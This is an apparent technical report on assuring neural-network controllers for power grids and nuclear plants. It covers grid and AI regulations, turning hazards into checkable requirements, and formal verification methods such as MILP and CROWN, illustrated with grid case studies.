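Under the main criterion, the grid must still perform as required if one component of the scheme fails when needed, and must survive if one component causes the scheme to act when it shouldn't. NERC relaxes this criterion for schemes with limited impact. If a reviewer treated a trained network as one component, the owner would need a backup that works without it, and a second copy of the same network wouldn't be enough. It is unclear whether reviewers would treat a network this way, since the criterion fits relays and communication links more naturally.

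NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that responds to "predetermined" system conditions. If a neural network learned from simulations when to trip a generator, the conditions for tripping are fixed, but no engineer wrote them down, so they may be hard to describe to the coordinator. The definition also excludes ordinary generator controls such as voltage regulators and speed governors. A neural network used for one of these would not need the special review, even if it were installed on thousands of generators.

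NERC has published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time system operations. The paper isn't binding, so a company that wants to install a neural controller still has to work from standards written for other equipment.

### What stands in place of a safety case

None of these procedures requires a safety case in the nuclear sense. The owner shows compliance with a code, the planner shows that the simulated grid survives a list of events, and the operator keeps the real grid within the resulting limits. Some energy networks do need safety cases. In Britain, a company that conveys gas through a network must have one accepted by the Health and Safety Executive. Electricity networks there have safety duties too, but no equivalent document.

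One explanation is that grid rules mainly protect supply. A controller failure usually causes a loss of power, which operators can restore. An outage is still serious for a hospital or someone on a ventilator at home, and a cascade can affect millions of people, so the difference from nuclear safety is smaller than it first appears.

### Ofgem's position in Britain

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has added no binding rules for AI control. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (May 2026) is good-practice guidance. Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework appropriate for AI, so the owner of a neural controller still has to meet the same licence conditions and codes as everyone else.

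The parts that bear on control start from Ofgem's premise that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Ofgem gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. Like the three nuclear agencies, it doesn't distinguish here between large models and very small networks.

Ofgem concludes that the broader system around the AI component will probably contribute much of the reliability. It suggests guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, conventional engineered protection, and independent monitoring, such as comparison with a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the plant). This is close to the architecture the nuclear regulators favour. Ofgem's example of a failure is an inappropriate shutdown that sets off a cascade. It also warns that the AI component and its surroundings will probably change through ageing and through changes in signal sampling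 and timing.

For black boxes, the guidance adds that a malfunction may look exactly like normal operation unless someone runs extra checks. The organisation then has to consider the remaining uncertainty and decide whether it can tolerate the risk, whereas a nuclear licensee has to persuade an inspector that the risk is tolerable.

Most of Ofgem's May additions concern transparency and explainability, and Ofgem links the change to AI in customer service, pricing and automated decisions about people. The examples on vulnerable customers, privacy and redress have little to do with control. However, the new practice includes recording the basis for AI decisions in enough detail for others to review the inputs where necessary. For a controller, that would mean logging measurements, commands and the version of the neural network that produced the commands.

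Ofgem also lists AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, among the frameworks that companies should consider in proportion to the risk. The same list includes the joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. A grid company that wrote a safety case for its neural controller would therefore be doing something that Ofgem suggests but nobody requires.

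In the AI Reg Lab, companies test real or hypothetical uses of AI against the guidance with a panel of experts, but its two 2026 reports don't fill the gap. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) report on the February session covers a generative AI system for sorting old asset records. Participants worried that synthetic data could introduce safety-critical errors or create misplaced confidence, which matters indirectly for control because planning models depend on such records. The first lesson in the *AI Reg Lab* report on the July session, which covers investment decisions, is that AI should support decisions and people should remain accountable for them. That makes sense for a board with weeks to choose between two substations, but it is hard to apply to a frequency controller that has about a second to act. Ofgem presents both sets of findings as participants' views, not its own position.

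In *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that closed on 12 August, Ofgem asked what level of rigour suits safety-critical uses and what role independent audits or certification should play. The questions on critical infrastructure and resilience are the most relevant to a controller, while others cover fair treatment, pricing and vulnerable customers. Ofgem wrote that its early discussions suggested the sector lacks a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient and struggles to fit AI into existing safety and operational frameworks. It proposed no new requirements and planned to consult formally in early 2027 if the case for guidance was strong.

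In a follow-up consultation, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, Ofgem seeks feedback on a proposal to introduce good-practice guidance. If the final measure is only guidance, it may describe good evidence, but it won't oblige companies to produce it. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the trade association techUK wants government and regulators to go further and work out with industry when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. It also wants them to map where AI is used across critical infrastructure and who is responsible for it.

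Ofgem may get better evidence from trials. Its *AI Technical Sandbox* (2026) consultation proposes a 12-month pilot, and the May guidance describes the sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI systems before live deployment. A neural voltage controller would be a good candidate because none of the published exercises has covered one.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it may not cover most neural controllers. Annex III, as SpringLex reproduces it, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of electricity, so whether a controller is covered depends on what counts as a safety component.

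Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, but that aren't necessary for the system to function. A neural network that disconnects load to prevent a collapse probably fits this description. One that sets generator outputs every five minutes probably doesn't, because the grid can't run without dispatch, even though a bad dispatch could cause a collapse. The load-following controller would fall outside for the same reason. A recital only guides interpretation, so a court could read the Annex more broadly.

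The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, a much clearer case than anything in grid control. Its draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls a "narrow gateway". Eurelectric (2025), the electricity industry's European association, asked the Commission to keep the scope narrow by including only AI that directly affects safety components and leaving out supporting algorithms.

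If a system does qualify, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name) needs the following evidence.

- A risk management process that runs throughout the system's life, with tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets beforehand (Article 9).
- Training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 10).
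- Technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12).
- Instructions for use, and a design that lets people oversee the system and intervene (Articles 13 and 14).
- An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with the accuracy figures stated in the instructions (Article 15).

A provider could use much of this evidence in a safety case, but the Act doesn't require an argument connecting the evidence to a hazard on the grid. The provider also chooses the thresholds. For critical infrastructure, Article 43 lets the provider check its own conformity without an outside certification body.

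These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original Act also exempted systems already in service on the start date unless their design changed significantly afterwards. It is debatable whether retraining alone is such a change, but there is a good argument that it is if the controller's behaviour is in its weights.

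### Comparison with nuclear practice

The table compares British nuclear practice with the grid rules and the AI Act.

| | British nuclear practice | Grid codes and standards | EU AI Act, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to show what? | The licensee shows that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | The owner shows compliance with the code; planners and operators show that the grid survives listed events | The provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements |
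| Is there a required number? | Yes, for any reliability the safety case relies on | Limits on flows, voltage and frequency, but no failure probability for the controller | The provider sets its own metrics and thresholds |
| Is there an independent assessor? | Yes, separate from the supplier, in addition to the regulator | The system operator or reliability coordinator reviews some equipment and schemes | Not for critical infrastructure |

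Nuclear and grid requirements differ most in the burden of proof. A nuclear licensee has to address any hazard that the controller could plausibly cause, including ones that nobody has listed. The owner of a grid controller has to pass the tests in the grid code. The grid operator then takes on most of the remaining risk, and may not know that the controller uses a neural network.

Grid engineers do use probabilities elsewhere, as in Britain's target that generation should fall short for no more than three hours a year on average. For automatic schemes, the reliability is only implied by the test interval. NERC's standard requires a functional test at least every six years for most remedial action schemes. If a hidden fault that only this test can reveal develops once in 100 years on average, it goes unnoticed for about three years, and the scheme is out of action roughly 3 percent of the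 time. That would support the 1 in 10 probability of failure that British nuclear inspectors usually credit to their lowest class of computer system, but not the 1 in 100 of the class above. Self-monitoring finds many hardware faults sooner, but neither it nor the periodic test is likely to find a region of inputs where the network has been wrong since it was trained.

An independent reviewer, such as a nuclear team, could obtain the network's weights and look for such regions by trying to make it misbehave. The grid's reviewers don't have to do this. A reliability coordinator checks how a scheme affects the grid, and a system operator checks test results against the grid code.

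## Turning a plant hazard into a requirement that can be checked

A reviewer needs to know what counts as misbehaviour before searching a trained network for it. For the load-following controller, engineers must start from what could harm people and work down to statements that a program or a test can check. All the figures for this controller are invented.

### From the hazard to unsafe commands

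*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) repeats three criteria for a hazard from the safety researchers Leveson and Thomas. A hazard is a state of the whole system, it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the system doesn't need to be in it to do its job. "The network commands the wrong rod speed" fails the first criterion because it describes one component. "The reactor runs at full power" fails the third because running at full power is part of the reactor's job. "The core produces more heat than the coolant can safely remove" meets all three. *RIL-1101*, a US document on digital safety systems, instead uses "hazard" to mean the potential for harm.

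The next step is to find how the controller could contribute to the hazard. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this by examining each command that passes between parts of a system. The nuclear industry has evaluated and applied STPA since about 2011, according to a study sponsored by the NRC. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The paper lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and all four apply to control rod commands.

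| How the command is unsafe | Example for the load-following controller |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | It withdraws rods when power is already near its limit |
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | It leaves the rods still while power climbs past demand |
| The timing is wrong | It starts to insert rods 30 seconds too late |
| The duration is wrong | It keeps withdrawing rods after power has reached demand |

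Negating each row gives a constraint on the controller, such as "do not withdraw rods near the power limit". *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) uses such constraints as the safety properties. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that no study it covered analyzed anything smaller than a whole component, so the analysis treats a neural network as a single unit. That is enough for writing requirements, which only have to restrict the network's outputs.

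It is less useful for finding out why the network would give an unsafe command. To investigate that, Senczyszyn and colleagues divided a drone's mission into phases and planned tests of the trained network in each phase with noisy sensors, delayed signals and slow actuators. For a reactor, the phases might be falling, steady and rising power. Such tests can reveal unsafe commands that the analysts missed but, as Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge, they give no formal guarantee. Adelard also wants researchers to compile the typical ways in which AI systems go wrong, with a matching list of prompts for hazard analysts.

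### Setting the target and dividing it

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a fault tree to connect the hazard to a numerical requirement. The tree has the unwanted event at the top and the component failures that could cause it below. Engineers assign a tolerable probability to the top event and work out how much each component may contribute to it.

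Here the top event is a power excursion that the protection system fails to stop, and the tolerable rate is one in a million per year. The reactor makes 500 power manoeuvres a year, and the protection system, which trips the reactor at 110 percent power, fails on 1 in 10,000 demands. A manoeuvre lasts from one change in demand to the next, about 17.5 hours on average, so failures during steady running count as well. If the failures are independent,

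unprotected excursions per year = 500 × *p* × 0.0001

where *p* is the chance that the controller and its runtime gate let power reach the trip level during one manoeuvre. To keep the result at or below 0.000001, they may challenge the protection system at most 0.01 times a year. That is once in a century, or 2 in 100,000 per manoeuvre.

The builder can't relax this requirement by claiming a more reliable trip, because 1 in 10,000 is already the best figure ONR will credit to one computer-based system. The controller and gate share the 2 in 100,000, and the gate's part depends on the evidence for the gate. The calculation also assigns them the entire budget, but on a real reactor, turbine faults and operator errors can drive power up too. If those used half the budget, the controller and gate would be allowed 0.005 challenges a year.

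The one-in-a-million figure has no standard source. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use, including ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) and a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The railway rule would be convenient here, because a plant may have records of how often its present controller caused a trip. In Britain, meeting a numerical target wouldn't be enough, since the licensee would still have to make any further reduction in risk that is reasonably practicable.

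### When the controller and the trip fail together

Even a small amount of dependence between the two failures ruins this multiplication. Suppose a fraction *c* of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the trip. The rate of unprotected excursions is then approximately

0.01 × (0.0001 + *c*) per year.

If *c* is 1 percent, this gives about one excursion in 10,000 years, a hundred times the tolerable rate. Even if *c* is only 1 in 10,000, the rate is twice what is tolerable. So the builder needs evidence about shared causes that is roughly as strong as the evidence for the trip itself.

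A shared model is a less obvious cause than the shared power sensor mentioned earlier. If engineers trained the network on a reactor model and used the same model to choose the trip settings, one error in the model could affect both. The controller might also create an unusual power distribution in the core that the trip's detectors measure badly, so a trip with an excellent record on ordinary demands could do worse on those the controller causes. Adelard adds that even an AI system with no safety function may stress other plant systems if it fails frequently.

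Engineers can write a requirement such as "no sensor that feeds the network also feeds the trip", which a reviewer can check on a wiring diagram. There is no similar diagram for shared assumptions, so someone has to go through them one at a time.

### Choosing the operating envelope

A requirement can be checked only if it states the range of conditions it covers, called its envelope. For the load-following controller, the envelope keeps the earlier limits on demand (50 to 100 percent, changing by at most 5 points a minute) and on sensor error (0.5 points). It also needs ranges for coolant temperature, rod position, fuel age, signal delay and the xenon left by earlier operation. The requirement may be false or impossible to prove if the envelope is too wide, but the reactor will often leave an envelope that is too narrow.

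Some of the conditions are easy to overlook. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to control the concentration of boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the coolant, in a simulated pressurised-water reactor during load-following. The networks receive the turbine's power profile 30 minutes in advance, so a sudden request from the grid would fall outside the experiment's conditions. The networks' performance fell sharply in tests on conditions unlike the training data.

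The demand may also conflict with a limit. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), one load-following request would have pushed a temperature above its maximum, and a separate algorithm changed the target power to prevent this. A specification that requires both following demand and staying below the temperature limit should define which has priority.

Someone or something also has to detect when the plant leaves the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues handled this well in their flight test, which assumes daylight, good visibility and no other traffic nearby. If another aircraft comes close, a safety pilot takes control. The reactor needs a similar arrangement for each boundary, perhaps a conventional controller that takes over when two power sensors disagree by more than a set amount.

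### Four kinds of property

| Kind of property | Requirement for the load-following controller |
|---|---|
| Limit on outputs | Whenever measured power is between 101.5 and 120 percent and the other inputs are within their stated ranges, the network doesn't command rod withdrawal. |
| Limit on states over time | From every permitted starting state, and for every demand signal in the envelope, true power never exceeds 105 percent. |
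| Stability | If demand is constant and true power starts within 2 points of it, power stays within 5 points of demand, comes within 1 point in ten minutes and remains there. |
| Bound on failure probability | For manoeuvres drawn at random as they occur in service, the chance that power reaches the trip level is at most 2 in 100,000. |

The limit on outputs concerns only the network, so a tool can check it without a reactor model. Its threshold follows from the 105 percent limit on power. Power can rise another 3 points after rod withdrawal stops, and the sensor may read 0.5 points low, so withdrawal has to stop at a reading of 105 − 3 − 0.5 = 101.5 percent. The 102 percent in the earlier examples did not allow for sensor error.

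To check the limit on states, engineers need a model of the reactor as well as the network. They also have to leave out starting states from which no controller could meet the requirement. For example, a reactor at 104 percent with its rods still moving out is within the limit, but may be about to exceed it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at a safe distance from another but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

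The requirement also needs a duration. A proof that covers ten minutes doesn't cover the eleventh unless the reactor always ends the ten minutes in a permitted starting state, so that the same proof applies again. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain this type of argument with a toy car at position *p*. The controller chooses a velocity *v* at least once every *T* seconds and has to keep *p* above zero. If *p* starts above zero and every choice satisfies *p* + *T·v* > 0, the car is still at a positive position when the controller next chooses, so it stays safe forever. This argument turns a limit on states into a limit on the controller's outputs, which is usually much easier to check.

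Stability means that small disturbances stay small and, in the version used here, die away. The requirement in the table covers only total power. Xenon can make power shift between the top and bottom of the core over about a day while the total hardly changes, and none of the network's four inputs would show this. Engineers would need a separate requirement for the distribution of power, and would have to give the network another input or have another controller manage the distribution.

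The bound on failure probability needs a description of how often each kind of manoeuvre occurs, which reliability engineers call an operational profile. Dong and colleagues define an image classifier's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it misclassifies, and the same idea works for manoeuvres. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from which manoeuvres the plant requires. If the network fails on every manoeuvre of one rare kind, and that kind makes up 1 in 1,000 manoeuvres, its failure probability is at least 1 in 1,000, fifty times the target of 2 in 100,000. The section on simulation covers how many tests are needed to support that target.

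Proving the limit on states would rule out failures inside the envelope, at least in the model, and leave the whole budget of challenges for conditions outside it. If the power sensor errs by more than 0.5 points once every ten years, 0.1 events a year fall outside the proof, ten times the permitted number of challenges. The builder then has to show that at least nine in ten of these events are harmless or handled by something else.

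### A property for the grid

The three lines from the earlier N-1 example can each carry 700 MW. Suppose a neural dispatch controller also sets the output *G* of a power station inside the city, anywhere from 0 to 400 MW, and the city's demand is *D*. Ignoring losses and reactive power, the lines carry *D* − *G* in equal shares. The requirement is that no line exceeds its rating for any demand between 800 and 1,600 MW, even after the loss of one line. Two lines can carry 1,400 MW, so this becomes

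*G* ≥ *D* − 1,400 for every *D* from 800 to 1,600 MW.

A verifier can check this as a limit on the network's output. At a demand of 1,600 MW, for example, the station must produce at least 200 MW. If the engineers extended the demand range to 1,900 MW, no controller could pass, because the station can't produce the 500 MW required.

### How requirements go wrong

Engineers often replace the hazard with something easier to measure. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained networks to imitate a model-predictive controller. To meet the safety limit, the axial offset (the difference in power between the two halves of the core as a share of the total) had to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value. The network that imitated the controller most closely broke this limit in about 47 of 1,000 simulated two-day runs,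 while a slightly less accurate one broke it in about 22 and the controller itself never did. A requirement on imitation error would therefore have selected the less safe of these two networks. Imitation error can still be a useful guide, since in the longer companion study on boron, with 20 training runs, the researchers' preferred design did better on both accuracy and safety.

The 105 percent limit on total power is also a proxy, because fuel overheats locally. Suppose total power is 90 percent and the upper half of the core produces 60 percent of it. That half then produces 54 percent of rated power, which is 8 percent more than the 50 percent it produces when the reactor is at full power and evenly balanced, even though total power is well below the limit.

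Omissions from the envelope can be just as serious. The requirements above don't cover start-up, because demand begins at 50 percent, and they assume a working sensor. If the power reading freezes at 80 percent while demand is 100 percent, the network may keep withdrawing rods without breaking the output limit, because measured power never reaches 101.5 percent.

Other requirements hold trivially. A network that never moves the rods satisfies the output limit, which is one reason to pair that limit with a requirement to follow demand. Mismatched units can cause the same problem less obviously. Engineers usually scale a network's inputs, so 100 percent power might enter as 1.0. If someone writes the condition as "input above 101.5", no real input meets it, and a verifier will prove the requirement almost instantly. Engineers can guard against this by using the verifier to find an input that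 meets the condition, then checking that it finds the fault in a deliberately bad network.

### A specification that its simulator contradicted

Prebet and colleagues found an error that was harder to spot in a published case study of a neural network that drives a car on a highway. They used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical motion. They proved that a car following another in a single lane never collides, however long the trip, if every decision satisfies a condition they derived. To apply this proof to real networks, they had to compare the case study's written specification with the simulator that came with it.

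The specification and the simulator defined "brake" differently. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers the target speed by a step of 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. The proof didn't apply to networks trained with that configuration, so the researchers changed the setting and trained a new network.

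The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulator always supplied full braking power, and the cars in front rarely braked hard. The new network still crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when it had weak brakes and the car in front made an emergency stop, although every run began in a state where a crash was avoidable. The researchers trained another network with frequent emergency stops and assumed full braking power. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but a verifier found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour, and simulations based on them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. In 40 of those, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse.

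Prebet and colleagues trusted their formal model over the simulator because the written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that such a specification isn't always available and that the model can be wrong. A similar mismatch could arise with the load-following controller. In the requirement, the network's output is a rod speed, so an output of zero stops the rods. If the rod drive instead treats the output as a change to a target position, an output of zero leaves the old target in place, and the rods keep moving out until they reach it. A proof that the network never commands withdrawal above 101.5 percent would still be correct, but the rods could continue to withdraw above that level.

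## Proving limits on the network's outputs

The limit on outputs is the easiest of the load-following controller's requirements to prove. If a positive output means rod withdrawal, a verifier has to show that the output is not above zero for any input with measured power between 101.5 and 120 percent.

### A network with two units

A network with one input and two inner units is small enough to work through by hand. The units use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

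A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(2x − 1), f(x) = 2A − B, for x from −1 to 1.

For negative x, both units output zero, so f = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only A is active, so f = 2x, which rises to 1. Above 0.5, both are active, and f = 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The true range of f is therefore 0 to 1, which satisfies the requirement f ≤ 1.5 with a margin of 0.5.

Interval arithmetic is the least computationally intensive way to look for a proof. It works through the network, calculating a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. A lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, B also lies between 0 and 1, so f lies between 2·0 − 1 = −1 and 2·1 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove f ≤ 1.5. To reach 2, the network would need A = 1 and B = 0 together, but A is 1 only at x = 1, where B is also 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule out this combination because it calculates the limits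 for A and B separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

### The exact encoding

Engineers can get the exact answer from a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the sum *u* that enters a unit always lies between *L* and *U*, with *L* negative and *U* positive. A variable *r*, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active. Four constraints then fix the unit's output *z*:

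- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ u
- z ≤ U·r
- z ≤ u − L·(1 − r)

The two values of *r* give the two cases of ReLU. If *r* is 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ u, which together with z ≥ u gives z = u. If *r* is 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ u then requires u to be zero or negative.

The engineers write these constraints for every unit, add the limits of the input region and the linear equations between layers, and have a solver maximise the output. The small network has two yes-or-no variables, which give four combinations. B cannot be active while A is inactive, because that would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. The largest values of f in the other three combinations are 0, 1 and 1, so the solver returns 1, the true maximum.

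This method is sound and complete, so it settles every question if it runs for long enough. It can take a long time because each unit that could be in either state needs its own variable, and each variable can double the number of combinations. The load-following controller has at most 64 such variables. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

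The encoding is correct only if *L* and *U* are true bounds on x. If someone entered *U* = 0.25 for unit A by mistake, the constraints would exclude every x above 0.25 without warning, and the solver would report a maximum of 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives safe values for *L* and *U*, and tighter bounds usually make the solver faster.

### Bound propagation

The CROWN family of methods gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, then carries the lines back through the network, which bounds the output between two linear functions of the input. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to power grids.

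The upper line joins the unit's values at *L* and *U*. For unit A this gives A ≤ (x + 1)/2. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, so B ≥ α(2x − 1). Substituting both gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − α(2x − 1) = 1 + α + (1 − 2α)x.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the region and is easy to find. Plain CROWN picks α by a rule of thumb. The usual rule gives α = 0 here, and the resulting bound is 2, no better than interval arithmetic. α-CROWN adjusts the slope α to get the best bound. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and f ≤ 1.5 throughout the region. This bound is just tight enough to prove the requirement, but it can't prove a limit of 1.2, which f also satisfies.

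Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only loosens the result. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. The method is sound but incomplete, and when it fails, it usually returns "unknown" for a true property.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem in two and bound each half. Suppose it splits on whether unit A is active. If A is inactive, x is at most 0, so B is also inactive and f = 0. If A is active, its output is x, and choosing α = 1 for B gives f ≤ 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so f never exceeds 1.

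Splitting helps because a unit whose state is known is linear and needs no approximation. The verifier must still combine the units' formulas before it inserts numbers. With both units active, interval arithmetic alone would put 2A between 1 and 2 and B between 0 and 1, and would still report 2 as a possible value.

On a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases. It removes each case for which it proves the property and splits the others again. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds an input that breaks the property. β-CROWN makes this efficient by including the constraint from each split in the bound. In the case x ≥ 0, it can add β·x to the upper bound for any β ≥ 0, because this term is never negative there and so the bound remains valid. It then searches for the β that gives the tightest bound. GenBaB can split curved functions as well as ReLUs.

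| Method | Upper bound on f | Complete? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | No | One pass through the network |
| CROWN | 2 | No | A few passes |
| α-CROWN | 1.5 | No | Many passes, to adjust the slopes |
| Branch and bound with α-CROWN | 1 | Yes, given enough time | Can double with each split |
| MILP | 1 | Yes, given enough time | Can double with each uncertain unit |

All five are sound in exact arithmetic (the section on the installed controller covers rounding). For a controller with few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving each of the load-following controller's four ranges gives 16 smaller boxes, which is manageable. Halving every range for a network with 400 inputs would give more boxes than any computer could list.

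If the verifier reports a violation, it supplies an input that causes the violation, such as a measured power of 101.7 percent with demand at 100. Anyone can check the report by running the network on that input. A report that the property holds can't be checked this way, so the safety case depends on the verifier being correct.

### Classifiers for grid security

Power engineers have used these methods to measure how much ordinary testing misses. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied the MILP encoding to networks for security assessment, which label a pattern of generation and load as safe or unsafe. They knew of no earlier work that had done this for power systems.

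One of their cases shows why they wanted more than test accuracy. On a grid with 14 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect), a network labelled 99.8 percent of the 1,500 test points correctly. But only 15 of those points were truly safe, so a network that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99.0 percent.

Researchers trained networks with four inputs and three layers of 50 units on a nine-bus grid. Starting with every input at its minimum, they calculated how far all the inputs could rise with the network's output guaranteed to remain "safe". For one network, the limit was 32.7 percent of each input's range. The grid itself was safe only up to about 31.7 percent, an estimate based on a very large number of samples. The proof was correct about the network's output, but the network classifies some unsafe points just above the grid's limit as safe.

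The solver also found inputs that the network mislabelled, although they were close to correctly labelled points. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of these inputs to the training data for the nine-bus grid and retrained the network, which raised its accuracy on unseen points from 97.8 to 99.5 percent. In a safety case, such retraining belongs in development, before anyone tries to prove anything about the final network.

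Run time depended heavily on how many weights were zero. The calculation that starts from minimum inputs took 473 seconds for a network with all its weights and 2.1 seconds for one in which training had set 80 percent of them to zero. For networks with four layers of 100 units on a 162-bus grid, the solver found no answer for the full network in 50 minutes but solved the sparse one in about 22 seconds. The sparse network was also slightly more accurate on the test set. A builder who expects to need a proof should therefore plan for it when choosing the network, before training.

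The description of the input region also affects the limit that can be proved. A box of input ranges contains combinations that can't occur, such as generation that doesn't match the load. For the 162-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis looked for the smallest rise from zero generation at which the network could output "safe". The true figure was 66.2 percent. The solver returned 59.4 percent for the box alone and 65.2 percent after they required generation and load to balance. Someone proving a limit for the reactor would face the same choice, since measured power of 110 percent with cold coolant may be impossible. Excluding that combination makes the proof easier, but the safety case then needs evidence that it can't happen.

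### How much sampling misses

An error in a generator set-point can be measured in megawatts, which is hard to do for a wrong label. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that solve the optimal power flow problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits. It used the linear version, DC optimal power flow (DC-OPF), which treats voltage magnitudes as constant.

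They tested seven grids with between 9 and 300 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. For each grid they drew 100,000 load patterns, trained networks with three layers of 50 units on most of them, and recorded the worst violation of a limit in the whole data set. They used a MILP to calculate the worst violation over the entire range of allowed loads. The table gives averages over five networks for four of the grids.

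| Grid | Generator limits: worst in samples | Generator limits: worst by MILP | Line limits: worst in samples | Line limits: worst by MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 buses | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

On the smallest grid, the worst cases found by sampling were nearly as large as the calculated ones. Across all seven grids, the calculated worst cases averaged 6.7 times the sampled ones, and for lines on the 118-bus grid the ratio was 32.7. The worst generator violation on that grid equalled 23.5 percent of its maximum load, although the average error in the set-points was only 0.31 percent. On the 57-bus grid, the calculation ruled out any line overload anywhere in the region.

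The worst inputs were at the edges of the training range. In a grid with 99 loads, a random sample almost never puts most loads near an end of their range at once, which may explain why 100,000 samples missed these cases. When Venzke and colleagues trimmed 8 percentage points from each end of the input range without retraining, every worst case on the three grids they examined fell below 20 percent of its earlier size. They recommend training on a wider range than the network will receive in service. For example, the load-following controller could be trained on demand from 40 to 110 percent if its envelope is 50 to 100 percent.

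These guarantees may not hold for every input, because Venzke and colleagues saved time by fixing the state of any unit that had never changed state in the training and test data, which was more than half of them. If such a unit changes state for an input between the samples, the encoded network differs from the trained one, and the proof doesn't cover that input. Running the worst inputs through the trained networks would confirm that the violations are real, so the finding that sampling misses a lot is probably safe. The claim that no worse violations exist is less certain. In a safety case, the builder should fix only units that the verifier has proved cannot change state.

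### Faster proofs on graphics processors

By 2023 specialised verifiers had overtaken general MILP solvers, but they were designed mostly for image classifiers and didn't fit grid problems well. One obstacle was that a grid has hundreds of limits to check at once. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, got round this with the identity

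min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If *a* and *b* are the margins to two limits, one extra ReLU computes the smaller. Adding layers of such units to the trained network makes it output the smallest of all the margins, so the verifier only has to prove that this output is never negative.

One test of this approach used a 300-bus grid with 68 generator limits and a neural network with 1,000 units in ten layers. Each load could vary by 25 percent either way. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, finished a proof in 18 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial MILP solver Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

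The 18-second proof was for limits set at 120 percent of the generators' normal limits. At the normal limits the property was false, and both tools found violations. It was still false at 110 percent. The proof therefore showed that the network might overload a generator, but never by more than a fifth. This is still useful because a simple limiter can cut each command back to the generator's rating, but another generator then has to supply the missing power.

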